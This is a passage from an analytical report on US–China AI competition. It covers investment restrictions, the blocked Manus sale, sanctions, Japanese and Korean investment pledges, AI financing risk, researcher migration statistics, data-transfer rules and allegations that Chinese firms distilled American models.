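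Congress put the programme into law in December 2025 through the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, part of the annual defence bill. The act extends the programme to supercomputing and hypersonic weapons, and to Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. The Treasury has until March 2027 to write the new rules. A president could have withdrawn the executive order as part of a trade deal, but can't repeal a law without Congress. The limits are therefore more durable, and harder to offer as a concession in negotiations.

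The rule probably costs Chinese AI companies little funding. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found in *U.S. Outbound Investment into Chinese AI Companies* (2023) that American investors took part in 17 per cent of investment deals in such companies between 2015 and 2021. American venture investment in China had fallen sharply before the rule began. DeepSeek, the developer that alarmed American investors most, grew out of a Chinese hedge fund and did not need foreign backers.

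### How China stopped the sale of Manus

China screens deals in the other direction. A start-up founded in China developed Manus, an AI agent that carries out tasks such as research on its own. Benchmark, a Californian venture fund, led a $75 million investment in the company in April 2025, and the US Treasury asked whether the outbound rule covered the deal. The company then moved its headquarters to Singapore. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy it for more than $2 billion.

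The following month China's Commerce Ministry said it would examine whether the sale complied with Chinese rules on technology exports and investment. In April 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, prohibited the purchase and told the parties to undo it.

Both companies had something to lose in China, though neither had its headquarters there. Chinese authorities had reportedly stopped two of Manus's founders from leaving the country in March, and Meta had earned about $18 billion in 2024 from advertisers based in China, roughly nine times the price of Manus.

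The United States has long claimed similar powers over foreign purchases, which the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States reviews. In 2018 President Trump blocked a $117 billion bid for the American chip designer Qualcomm by Broadcom, which was then based in Singapore. But the American government was protecting a company in the United States, whereas Beijing applied its veto to a company that had already left China.

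Blocking the sale kept Meta from acquiring a team and its technology, but it did not win China a concession from Washington. It may also lower what venture investors will pay for Chinese AI start-ups, because they make their money when a start-up is sold or lists its shares, and Beijing can forbid a sale to the richest buyers. Founders who want American money also have a reason to leave China earlier, before they have built anything officials would want to keep. Beijing seems willing to accept these risks. In spring 2026 it reportedly told several AI companies to refuse American investment unless the government approved, so both governments now restrict American investment in Chinese AI companies.

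### Sanctions through the dollar

Banks around the world settle dollar payments through accounts at American banks. If the US Treasury puts a company on its main sanctions list, American banks must refuse the company's payments. Foreign banks that keep serving it risk losing access to dollars, so most refuse as well.

The same position lets Washington gather information, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. *Geoeconomic Pressure* (Clayton, Coppola and colleagues, 2025) describes how Washington pressed HSBC, a British bank that needs access to dollars, to disclose transactions linked to Huawei. American prosecutors used bank records in their case against Huawei's finance chief, Meng Wanzhou, whom Canada had arrested at their request in 2018.

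Washington has also used a milder measure that only cuts a company off from American investors. In December 2021 the Treasury applied it to SenseTime, a Chinese AI company known for facial recognition, days before its planned share listing in Hong Kong. SenseTime postponed the sale, excluded American buyers and went ahead within weeks. It still raised about $740 million, much of it from state-backed investors, though at the bottom of its planned price range. The ban did little harm on its own because SenseTime could find other investors, which was far easier than replacing dollar payments would have been.

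Clayton and colleagues estimate how much of American and Chinese power over other countries comes from finance. They measure power over a country as the profits its companies would lose if they could no longer buy the inputs a coalition controls. Using data for 2019, they find that nearly all of China's power comes from trade in goods, and that finance matters only to its power over Singapore. American power also comes from trade in goods, but finance is an important part of American power over most countries.

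The estimate doesn't isolate AI, and it credits the United States with the power of a coalition that includes the euro area, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. It assumes all these governments would cooperate, but the Dutch dispute over ASML suggests Washington could not always count on that.

Russia's preparations for sanctions reduced the coalition's share of its imported financial services from 94 per cent to 84 per cent before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Clayton and colleagues calculate that this roughly halved the coalition's financial power over Russia. China is expanding its own payment system, CIPS, and India has built one too. In their article for the IMF, Clayton and colleagues argue that a dominant power can do better by credibly limiting its use of coercion, because other countries then have less reason to pay for alternatives.

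Clayton and colleagues used a language model to sort through company earnings calls and found that firms are much more likely to leave a market because of financial sanctions or export controls than because of tariffs. Tariffs more often lead them to change prices or suppliers.

### What Japan and South Korea promised

In 2025, Japan promised to invest $550 billion in the United States, and South Korea promised to invest $350 billion. In return, Washington reduced the general tariff on their goods to 15 per cent. South Korea's rate would otherwise have been 25 per cent, and $150 billion of its pledge is for shipbuilding, according to The Korea Times' *1st US project under tariff pact nears finish line* (2026).

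Under Japan's memorandum with the United States, the US president chooses the investment projects on the advice of a committee chaired by the Commerce Secretary. Japan then has 45 working days to provide the money. It may refuse, but the United States may then raise its tariffs again.

The division of the proceeds also favours the United States. The two countries split them equally until Japan has recovered its money with interest, after which the United States takes 90 per cent (春夏冬, 2026, *対米投資のJBIC事業規模10兆円、財務省が圧縮を論点に 融資承諾は見込み総額の約8.4％*). Suppose Japan put $10 billion into a power station that paid out $1.5 billion a year. Japan's half would be $750 million, so it would take more than 13 years to recover its investment, even without interest. After that, it would receive $150 million a year.

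South Korea's agreement limits its cash investments to $20 billion a year. Its government had insisted on a limit because $350 billion was more than four-fifths of its foreign-currency reserves, and buying that many dollars quickly could have made the won fall sharply.

The European Union gave up less control over its money. Its agreement has no investment fund that Washington can direct, but commits the bloc to buying at least $40 billion of American AI chips (Stan, 2026, *Japan says progress made on $550B pact*).

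### What they have paid

| | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Total pledge | $550 billion | $350 billion |
| Money by early October 2026 | $11 billion in agreed loans | $2.4 billion paid |
| Share of the pledge | 2 per cent | 0.7 per cent |
| Main use so far | gas power stations | a gas power station |

The Japanese figure covers loans that banks had agreed to by the end of September, so the amount paid out could be smaller. The state-owned Japan Bank for International Cooperation (JBIC) provided only $3.7 billion of it, and private banks agreed to lend most of the rest. The two governments had announced seven projects worth up to $130 billion, but only five had loan agreements.

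About 96 per cent of the loans are for gas power stations in Ohio, Pennsylvania and Texas. How much of this counts as AI investment depends on who buys the electricity. The first chip project, a factory in New York State, came in October 2026. It will start at about $10 billion and could grow to $21 billion (春夏冬 (2026), in *対米投資で初の半導体案件、NY州に約100億ドル 年内着工、最大210億ドルへ拡大も*). Japan's trade minister, Ryosei Akazawa, has said that AI and chips will carry "very significant weight" in the next round.

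South Korea's first payment has a closer link to AI. It is for a gas plant in Encinal, Texas, meant to supply AI data centres (Ko, 2026, *Korea begins US investment but trade pressure persists*). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Fact Sheet* (2026) lists a cost of $22.3 billion and a capacity of about 6.5 gigawatts, with the first stage due in 2029 and the rest by 2032. The finished plant would cover four to five months of the growth that Smith and colleagues expect in American data centres' grid connections.

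Japan and South Korea have both found ways to slow the payments. Japan's JBIC may lend only where it is confident of repayment, and the memorandum with Washington may not override Japanese law. In October Japan's finance ministry questioned JBIC's plan to commit another ¥10 trillion (about $65 billion) to American projects in the next fiscal year, because loans had been slower than expected (春夏冬). South Korea set up a state company in June to manage its pledge (CNA, *South Korea launches company to manage US$350 billion US investment pledge*, 2026). It then argued with Washington over who would own the Texas plant and who would pay if its cost rose (Nam, *Korea's 1st US investment project stalled over unclear terms*, 2026). The U.S. Department of Commerce says Washington intends to let Korean companies supply turbines and other equipment to similar projects, so some of the money may return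 to South Korea.

A rough calculation explains why Seoul agreed. South Korea exported about $128 billion of goods to the United States in 2024, so a tariff ten percentage points lower is worth at most $13 billion a year. Its investments are capped at $20 billion a year, and even at that rate it would gain from the deal unless it expected to lose almost two-thirds of the money. It would gain more by investing more slowly while keeping the lower tariff.

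But that assumes the United States will keep its side of the bargain. After the first payment, Trump threatened to double tariffs unless South Korea joined a $54 billion gas project in Alaska. The United States had already imposed a separate 12.5 per cent tariff on some Korean goods over forced labour and was also investigating Korean overcapacity (Ko). Each new demand makes compliance less valuable to Japan and South Korea and gives them another reason to pay in small instalments.

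The pledges are therefore good evidence that the United States can use access to its market to win investment promises, but much weaker evidence that it can raise money for AI this way. Even the full $11 billion of Japanese loans is less than 2 per cent of what the four largest American spenders planned to invest in 2026.

### What a funding stop would do

On 5 November 2026 the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell by 5.5 per cent. That left it about 12 per cent below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. Investors worried about how companies were financing AI, whether it would earn enough and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data-centre construction.

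Three weeks later the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It is circular because suppliers finance their own customers. Nvidia and Amazon, for example, invested in OpenAI, which spends heavily on Nvidia's chips and Amazon's cloud. If OpenAI could not pay its bills, Nvidia and Amazon would each lose an investment and a customer. The Bank thinks trouble in one part of the financial system is now more likely to reach others, although it found that market swings had spread little so far.

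The Bank of England expects hyperscalers to sell more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as the year before and about 8 per cent of all bonds from financially sound companies (Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026)). It estimates their total potential exposure at just over $4 trillion, including debt, leases, guarantees and promises to buy equipment (EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026)). Meta's guarantee for Hyperion, for example, would not appear in a count of its bonds.

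If investors stopped buying these bonds, the four largest companies could still pay for roughly half of their planned spending from their own income, since the $305 billion is nearly half of the $650 billion they planned to spend. American companies get about 6.4 times as much new compute as Chinese ones, according to the AI Futures Project figures cited earlier. If American purchases halved and Chinese purchases did not change, the ratio would still be about 3.2.

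The chips already in data centres would also keep working. When American telecoms companies went bankrupt after 2000, their fibre-optic cables stayed in the ground and new owners used them cheaply. But AI chips wear out or become outdated in about five years, so a long slump would damage the American lead more than a short one.

Independent AI developers would suffer first, because they depend on investors for money that hyperscalers earn from other businesses. Some of those investors are borrowing too. In September 2026 SoftBank announced a record sale of foreign-currency bonds worth about ¥1.76 trillion, partly to put another $10 billion into OpenAI (News On Japan's *SoftBank Expands AI Investments With 1.76 Trillion Yen Bond Issue*).

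A foreign government would struggle to cause such a stop on purpose. Japan owns more than $1 trillion of US government bonds, and in May 2025 its finance minister, Katsunobu Kato, said it could use them as leverage in trade talks. He withdrew the suggestion within days. Selling the bonds quickly would have lowered the value of those Japan still held and pushed up the yen, which hurts its exporters. China has shown, perhaps unintentionally, that it can move share prices in another way. DeepSeek's release of a cheap and capable model in January 2025 helped cut Nvidia's market value by almost $600 billion in a day, but the shares recovered within months.

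A slump would probably weaken Washington's bargaining position before the United States lost its lead in compute. Nvidia and ASML can do without many Chinese customers while other customers are queuing for their products, but they would lobby much harder to sell to China if those other orders disappeared. American AI developers would also need Gulf and Japanese money more than they do now, and the governments behind that money could ask for more chips or lower tariffs in return.

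## Talent: visas, travel limits and returning researchers

Governments can ration chips and direct state banks' lending, but researchers largely decide for themselves where to work. Countries cannot stockpile researchers, and those who move take knowledge with them that border checks cannot inspect. The country they leave keeps some of that knowledge because colleagues who share it stay. Governments compete to attract skilled people and sometimes stop them from leaving, but there is little evidence that either practice gives them leverage over other governments.

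### Where AI researchers train and work

The usual way to count leading AI researchers is to look at who publishes at NeurIPS, the field's best-known conference. The think tank MacroPolo took a sample of 675 authors from 2019 and recorded where each had earned a first degree, a rough guide to nationality, and where each worked. It did the same for 2022. The Economist then applied the method to 600 randomly chosen papers from 2025, with almost 4,000 authors. The earlier figures in the table come mostly from Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*

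| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 29 per cent | nearly half | half |
| Working in the United States | 59 per cent | 42 per cent | 32 per cent |
| Working in China | 11 per cent | 28 per cent | 37 per cent |
| Those with Chinese first degrees who stayed in China | about a third | 58 per cent | 68 per cent |

China overtook the United States mainly by training more researchers and keeping them. Authors with Chinese first degrees who worked in America made up about 16 per cent of the total in 2019 and, by The Economist's figures, about 11 per cent in 2025 (35 per cent of the 32 per cent of authors who worked there). But NeurIPS accepted about 1,400 papers in 2019 and 5,290 in 2025, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. The number of these researchers in America has therefore probably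 more than doubled, while the number in China has grown roughly tenfold.

Counting conference papers also makes China look stronger than it is. Chinese academics often need them for promotion, while many of the best American researchers work at companies that publish little. *The Great Divide* (Lang, Duranton and colleagues, 2026), a study by the consultancy BCG, puts the United States ahead in talent. It counts highly ranked researchers and institutions as well as AI job titles on LinkedIn, which no longer runs a service in China and so misses many people there. The Economist simply extended the trend of the past decade to project that China could have twice as many top researchers as America by 2028.

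### Who stays in America and who goes home

Sheehan and Zhuang tracked the 100 researchers in the 2019 sample who had first degrees from China and worked at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to China and three were elsewhere. Despite years of visa delays and espionage investigations, the share who stayed was close to the roughly 90 per cent of Chinese doctoral students who have historically stayed in the United States.

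The Economist found signs of more departures. Among Chinese NeurIPS authors with graduate degrees from abroad, the share who had returned to China rose from 12 per cent in 2019 to 28 per cent in 2025. The two findings can both be true, because Sheehan and Zhuang followed people who already had careers in America, while The Economist compared successive groups of authors, many of them younger. The Economist's figure may also be somewhat high, because researchers who join secretive American companies may stop publishing and drop out of the sample, while those who return to Chinese universities probably stay in it.

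A few returning researchers can matter a great deal. Yang Zhilin earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and returned to China in 2023 to found Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3. Of the other nine who returned, one also founded a company and five became professors at leading Chinese universities.

DeepSeek relied less on returnees. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) traced the careers of the 223 researchers who wrote the company's first five papers. Zegart and Johnston's June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution covers 356 researchers and seven papers. Of the 271 whose affiliations they could establish, 145 had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Another 80 had worked or studied in the United States, and most of those are now in China.

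Foreign experience may be more common among DeepSeek's core researchers. Only ten of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers are known to have spent their whole careers in China. The Economist reports that none of the core contributors to DeepSeek's R1 model held a foreign degree, but researchers can work abroad without earning a degree there. Still, more than half of the authors whose careers are known had never been at an American institution, so the United States could not have retained them or prevented their training by changing the number of visas it offered.

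### What the 89 per cent figure measures

Fortune (2026) and many other outlets have reported that the number of AI researchers moving to the United States fell by 89 per cent between 2017 and 2025. The figure comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which uses data from the London company Zeki. Zeki follows the careers of 658,000 leading AI authors and inventors in 21 countries, not including China.

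The figure measures movement, not the number of researchers in the country. In 2025 the United States had 220,520 of the people Zeki tracks, more than four times as many as India, which came second.

It probably does not measure arrivals alone either. The only migration series in Stanford HAI's chapter is net flow, or arrivals minus departures, which fell from 324.6 at its peak in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025. If the 89 per cent refers to this series, the net flow in 2017 was about 236:

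26 ÷ (1 − 0.89) ≈ 236

Net flow can fall this far even if arrivals fall only slightly. If 1,000 people arrived and 764 left, the net flow would be 236. If arrivals then fell by 10 per cent to 900 and departures rose to 874, the net flow would be 26.

The published values are all multiples of one-twelfth, which suggests that they are monthly averages over a year. If so, the American net gain in 2025 was about 312 people, very few compared with the 220,520 already there. Zeki assumes that people still live at their last known address until their public profiles show otherwise. Because people often update their profiles late, the newest figures miss some moves in both directions and may be too close to zero. Zeki does not cover China, so the series is a poor guide to movement between China and the United States.

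### Visas, grants and passports

The H-1B visa lets American employers hire foreign graduates for specialised jobs, and companies can obtain up to 85,000 new visas a year. On 19 September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new applications for workers coming from abroad. Foreign students who took jobs after graduating from American universities were generally exempt, and most Chinese AI researchers use this route.

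One federal judge upheld the fee in December 2025, according to Fortune. In June 2026 another judge, ruling on a case brought by 20 states, struck it down as a tax that only Congress could impose, according to the law firm Littler. The government could keep charging the fee for a few weeks while an appeals court considered the matter (University of Michigan International Center's *$100,000 H-1B Fee Invalidated* (2026)). On 24 July that court refused to restore the fee during the appeal, which it found unlikely to succeed (JURIST's *US appeals court continues ban on $100K fee for H-1B visas* (2026)).

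A large AI company could easily pay $100,000 for a researcher it wanted, but a university or a small start-up might not. Uncertainty about the rules may do more harm than the fee. Someone choosing where to take a doctorate has to guess what the rules will be five or six years later, and these rules changed several times within a year.

China announced its K visa for young foreign science and technology graduates in August, before Trump announced the fee, and it took effect less than two weeks after his announcement. Applicants don't need a job offer. Most of the researchers China hopes to win back are Chinese citizens and don't need a visa. For them, the government has recruitment schemes such as the Qiming Plan, which according to The Economist offers salaries above 700,000 yuan (about $100,000), research grants and help with housing. American institutions have sometimes made China more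 attractive to researchers. Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked about researchers' ties to China.

Beijing also tries to keep AI talent in China. In early 2025 officials reportedly advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers not to visit the United States, and DeepSeek's parent company reportedly held some employees' passports. Officials reportedly feared that travellers might reveal secrets or that the United States might detain them. In 2026 China went further and barred two founders of Manus from leaving the country. Such limits protect what these people know, but they could deter Chinese researchers abroad from returning, because they may not be free to leave again.

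Other governments saw an opportunity to recruit researchers. The European Union set aside €500 million for 2025 to 2027 to attract them, and Canada promised C$1.7 billion to recruit more than 1,000. Gulf states offer long-term residence and well-funded research posts. There is demand for such offers. When Canada opened 10,000 work permits to holders of US H-1B visas in 2023, it received enough applications to fill them within two days.

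The table below gives Stanford HAI's figures for several of these countries, with the monthly flows multiplied by 12.

| Country | Net flow in 2025, people a year | Leading AI authors and inventors living there |
|---|---|---|
| United States | +312 | 220,520 |
| United Kingdom | +62 | 34,370 |
| Saudi Arabia | +37 | 3,430 |
| United Arab Emirates | +31 | 3,090 |
| Germany | −29 | 48,520 |
| Canada | −85 | 31,450 |
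| India | −203 | 50,460 |

Even after its sharp fall, the American net gain was larger than the gains of all other countries combined, about 190 people. The two Gulf states gained more relative to their size, about 1 per cent of the researchers they had. Canada lost researchers, but its new programme came too late in 2025 to affect the result.

This elite group is a small part of the AI workforce. BCG (2025) estimated that the United States gained 32,000 AI workers from abroad over three years. It expected tighter immigration rules to affect top researchers more than ordinary AI workers.

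### Taiwan and South Korea try to keep chip engineers

A rival can gain some of TSMC's skill at raising yields by hiring its engineers. Since 2022 Taiwan has required people who work on government-funded key technologies to get permission to travel to China, and stealing such technologies for use abroad has carried a sentence of up to 12 years in prison. In March 2025 investigators accused 11 Chinese companies, including SMIC, of recruiting Taiwanese engineers illegally. The investigators said SMIC had used a company registered in Samoa to do this.

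South Korea has similar laws, but they are hard to enforce because an engineer can carry secrets out without taking a file. In December 2025 prosecutors charged ten people over the transfer of Samsung's memory technology to the Chinese company CXMT. One engineer had allegedly copied out hundreds of production steps by hand.

Companies in friendly countries recruit these engineers too. In 2024 a Seoul court barred a former SK Hynix researcher who knew its HBM designs from working for Micron until July 2024, two years after the researcher left SK Hynix. A two-year delay is useful because the industry changes so quickly. TSMC sued a former senior vice-president, Lo Wei-jen, in November 2025 after Lo joined Intel, which rejected the allegations. But neither Taiwan nor South Korea has used its engineers to demand anything from another government. Their laws protect the monopolies described earlier,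 and any leverage comes from the chips.

### Has withholding people ever won a concession?

The United States has come closest to restricting skilled people the way it restricts chip exports. In October 2022 it barred its citizens and permanent residents from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips without a licence. American toolmakers withdrew staff from Chinese plants within days, and ASML told its American employees to stop serving Chinese customers. Washington introduced the rule to slow China's chip industry and sought no concessions in return. Some people could escape the rule by changing nationality. Gerald Yin, who heads the Chinese toolmaker AMEC, gave up his American citizenship and became a Chinese citizen.

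China has also restricted foreign access to its skilled workers. In July 2025, Foxconn, which assembles iPhones, recalled more than 300 Chinese engineers from its factories in India, reportedly because Beijing wanted to keep manufacturing skills at home. Foxconn replaced some of them with Taiwanese engineers. China made no public demand of India, so the recall too looks like an attempt to slow a competitor. In October 2025, China's rare-earth rules restricted the help that Chinese experts could give to foreign projects.

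China's detention of two Canadians, Michael Kovrig and Michael Spavor, is the clearest case of a government gaining something by holding people, though their skills had nothing to do with it. China detained them in 2018, days after Canada arrested Huawei's Meng Wanzhou, and released them in September 2021, on the day Meng left Canada after a settlement with American prosecutors. China denied that the cases were connected.

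India's large pool of AI talent is hard to use as leverage because the Indian government wants other countries to admit its engineers. India has the second-largest group of researchers in Zeki's data, and AI skills appear on Indian LinkedIn profiles at three times the global average, according to ThePrint. But Indians abroad send home more than $130 billion a year, so keeping engineers at home would hurt India first. When Trump announced the H-1B fee, which fell mostly on Indians, India's foreign ministry warned of the harm to families. American courts stopped the fee, and India won no exemption through diplomacy.

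India has done better where other countries needed workers or wanted a trade deal. Germany said in 2024 that it would raise the number of visas for skilled Indians from 20,000 to 90,000 a year. Britain agreed in 2025 to exempt Indian employees on temporary postings from its social security contributions for up to three years. India's concessions in return included lower tariffs on British whisky and cars. Companies also open engineering offices in India when they cannot bring the engineers to America, which gives India jobs and investment but no obvious leverage over American policy.

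India may gain more from keeping its best researchers. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* found that nearly all the top Indian researchers in its 2019 sample had gone abroad, but a fifth of those in its 2022 sample had stayed.

### When AI does the coding

AI models now do much of the coding at the companies that develop them, which could make a large supply of engineers less valuable. A country with plenty of compute could run more AI agents instead of hiring more people. That would favour the United States, which leads in chips, and weaken India's position. Studies cited by Stanford HAI found a 26 per cent productivity gain in software development. At that rate 100 engineers can do the work of 126, which would not be enough for a country with half as many engineers as its rival to catch up. But those studies tested earlier coding assistants, and agents that complete whole tasks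 can save far more labour.

The opposing view is that the best people become more valuable, because someone still has to choose experiments and judge the results, and each person who does so can now direct far more work. Companies have acted as if this were true. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered some researchers more than $100 million to join its new "superintelligence" laboratory, and half of the staff on a leaked list came from China.

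These views are compatible if numbers come to matter less and a few hundred individuals matter more. Visa programmes for tens of thousands of engineers would then have less effect on the AI race, and governments would have a stronger reason to attract those few hundred people or stop them leaving. Researchers would also want to work where they could use the strongest models. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how, in June 2026, the US government required Anthropic to have a licence to provide its two most advanced models to any foreign person, even one living in the United States. A lasting rule of that kind would make American laboratories less attractive to the foreign researchers they depend on.

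Chip engineers may stay valuable for longer than programmers because they learn by working with particular machines, and the companies that own those machines don't share the production data.

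## Data as a bargaining asset

A chip factory's production data is valuable because outsiders cannot get it, but most of the data AI developers train on is much easier to obtain. Unlike oil, to which politicians often compare it, data is not used up, so any number of developers can train on the same file. A government cannot take data back after sharing it, so it can only threaten to withhold data it has not yet shared.

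Much of the text used to train language models comes from the public web, and the non-profit Common Crawl gives away copies of billions of pages. Even licensed text is cheap by the standards of AI. Reddit reportedly licensed its users' posts to Google in 2024 for about $60 million a year, less than the cost of two megawatts of capacity at Stargate UAE.

The scarce kinds of data are records that only one organisation holds (such as factory measurements and patients' histories), text in languages rarely used online, and problems that experts have worked through step by step. China may have an advantage in factory data. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that cheap open models help spread AI through factories and logistics networks, which then generate more real-world data. China installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots in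 2024, so few countries could collect as much factory data.

Data is worth little to a country that lacks the compute to use it. *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) includes this idea in its model of how much control a country has over its own AI. The model scores data and compute from 0 to 1, and part of the result depends on the product of the two scores. A country with 0.8 for data and 0.1 for compute has a product of 0.08. Perfect data would raise that only to 0.10, while doubling its compute would raise it to 0.16. The paper assumes that the scores should be multiplied, but the assumption fits India, which has speakers of many languages and few advanced chips.

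### Limits on sending data abroad

Governments often require companies to store data on servers inside the country. Singh and Sengupta point out that a foreign company can still manage or use the data there. China and the United States go further and restrict who may receive data.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Main rules | security assessments since 2022, relaxed in March 2024 | Justice Department rule, in force since April 2025 |
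| Recipients | anyone abroad | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Venezuela and people or companies tied to them |
| Data covered | "important data", or personal data on more than a million people (10,000 if sensitive) | bulk sensitive data, such as genomes of more than 100 Americans or health records of more than 10,000 |
| Effect | exporter needs the internet regulator's approval | bans data sales and access to bulk genomic data, and sets security conditions for many supplier, employment and investment contracts |

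By March 2025, the Chinese regulator had ruled on 44 applications to export important data and rejected seven. That rate is low, but companies that expected a refusal may not have applied. The US National Institutes of Health stopped institutions in the six countries from using its restricted databases, which include genetic data, just before the Justice Department's rule took effect. The rule is mainly a defence against spying and blackmail. It doesn't cover public web pages, so it hardly affects what a Chinese developer can use to train a language model.

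Tesla's experience in China shows how such limits can affect a company. Elon Musk told investors in January 2025 that China would not let Tesla send driving video abroad for training, and that the US government would not let Tesla do the training in China. Tesla used publicly available video of Chinese streets instead and released a city-driving feature there the following month. Some drivers soon reported that it broke local traffic rules. The limits made Tesla's product worse without keeping it off the market, and China is not known to have demanded anything from Washington in return for letting the video out.

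### Exchanging data for aid or access

In one of the clearest bargains over data, Israel agreed in January 2021 to give Pfizer weekly figures on its vaccination campaign, and it received enough early doses to vaccinate most of its adults within months. Israel's small population and good digital records let Pfizer learn quickly how well the vaccine worked. But Israel reportedly also paid a high price per dose, so the data was only part of what it offered.

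Governments and companies that ask poorer countries for data have usually been in the stronger position already. In 2018 Zimbabwe reportedly agreed to let the Chinese company CloudWalk use images of its citizens' faces in return for a facial-recognition system. CloudWalk wanted the images because its software was less accurate on dark skin. It is unclear how many it received.

The United States has made health data part of its new aid agreements in Africa. Kenya signed one in December 2025 that promised $1.6 billion over five years, and a week later its High Court suspended the data-sharing provisions. Zimbabwe refused a similar agreement worth $367 million, objecting that it would hand over data and biological samples with no guaranteed share in any resulting medicines. Zimbabwe lost the aid, which it needed more than the United States needed one country's records.

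South Korea held out much longer over its maps. Google had been asking since 2007 to export detailed map data, and Seoul refused for fear of exposing military sites. In its November 2025 trade agreement with Washington, Seoul promised to make data transfers easier, and in February 2026 it approved Google's request on conditions that protect those sites. American tariff pressure was probably a major reason for the approval, since the security problem had not changed.

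In other recent trade agreements, the United States has asked partners to give up the power to restrict data transfers. Malaysia promised in October 2025 to allow data to cross "trusted borders" and to consult the United States before signing certain digital agreements with other countries. Indonesia agreed to recognise American data protection as adequate, so that companies could send personal data to the United States. Both countries made these promises to get lower tariffs. The Supreme Court's ruling of February 2026 removed the legal basis for the rates they had negotiated, so they now have less reason to keep their promises.

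### Training on a rival's answers

American developers also produce valuable data whenever their models answer a question. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong model, the teacher, and trains a weaker one, the student, on the answers. Training adjusts the student's parameters until the student gives a high probability to each successive word the teacher wrote. A developer that wants the student to code better can ask the teacher for code.

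A student model usually learns more from a teacher model's written-out reasoning than from its final answers, which is one reason American developers hide much of their models' reasoning. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) adds that a teacher model can also be used to remove errors from training data or grade the student's own attempts.

The technique is ordinary, and Google uses it to make its smaller Gemini models from its larger ones, according to Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). The dispute is over using it on a competitor's model without permission, which breaks American developers' terms of service but is not necessarily a crime. According to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University openly described one such project in 2024. They selected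 about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. A developer pays for each answer once and can use it many times, which is attractive when compute is scarce.

### The allegations of September 2026

In a joint advisory, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and said the Chinese government probably knew about it. The companies allegedly reached the models through "transfer stations", which are resellers that hide where a request comes from, and shared premium subscriptions among teams.

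The table combines these allegations with Anthropic's own counts of suspicious exchanges with its Claude models, which the think tank SCSP collects in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. The Z.AI entry comes from *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026).

| Company | What the agencies allege | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | copied Claude and GPT-5 to improve coding and customer service | 28.8 million |
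| MiniMax | copied reasoning and coding from Claude and Gemini for its M2 model | 13 million |
| Moonshot | used GPT-4o for Kimi K2 and Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3 | 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | ran organised campaigns from late 2024 to train R1 and V3 | 150,000 |
| StepFun | copied coding and agent skills for Step 4 | no count |
| Z.AI | extracted billions of tokens (pieces of text) from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus | no count |

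The case against DeepSeek is weaker than the advisory suggests. The agencies say GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were among the models DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after R1 came out, so these models could only have helped with later versions.

DeepSeek also accounts for only a third of 1 per cent of the exchanges in the table. CNAS cites an estimate that 16 million exchanges contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, and compares this with the 6.4 billion tokens of examples used to fine-tune R1. At the same rate, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would contain about 1.4 billion to 3.8 billion tokens, less than R1's fine-tuning set, while MiniMax's would contain well over 100 billion. But Anthropic could count only the exchanges it detected on its own service, and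 DeepSeek may have relied more on other companies' models.

Beijing rejected the accusations. When American officials first accused Moonshot in July, China's Ministry of Commerce said in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) that the officials had no real evidence and that Chinese models had followed American ones too quickly to depend on copying. After the September advisory, the ministry called distillation a neutral technique and threatened countermeasures if Washington used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

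The argument about timing is not very strong. Anthropic reported that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release, and a developer can add data from a new model late in training. The ministry was right, though, that American companies learn from Chinese models too. Thinking Machines, an American developer, used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in training its Inkling model, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. This was legal because Moonshot had published Kimi K2.5.

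### How much distillation narrows the gap

Distillation can work very well on a narrow task. *The Distillation Game* (2026) reports that training a small open model on worked solutions from three commercial models raised its score on a school mathematics test from under 1 per cent to between 52 and 55 per cent. Training on questions and final answers alone raised it to only 3 per cent. The worked solutions added much less on a harder test, where the model scored 11 per cent after training on final answers alone and between 12 and 16 per cent after training on worked solutions.

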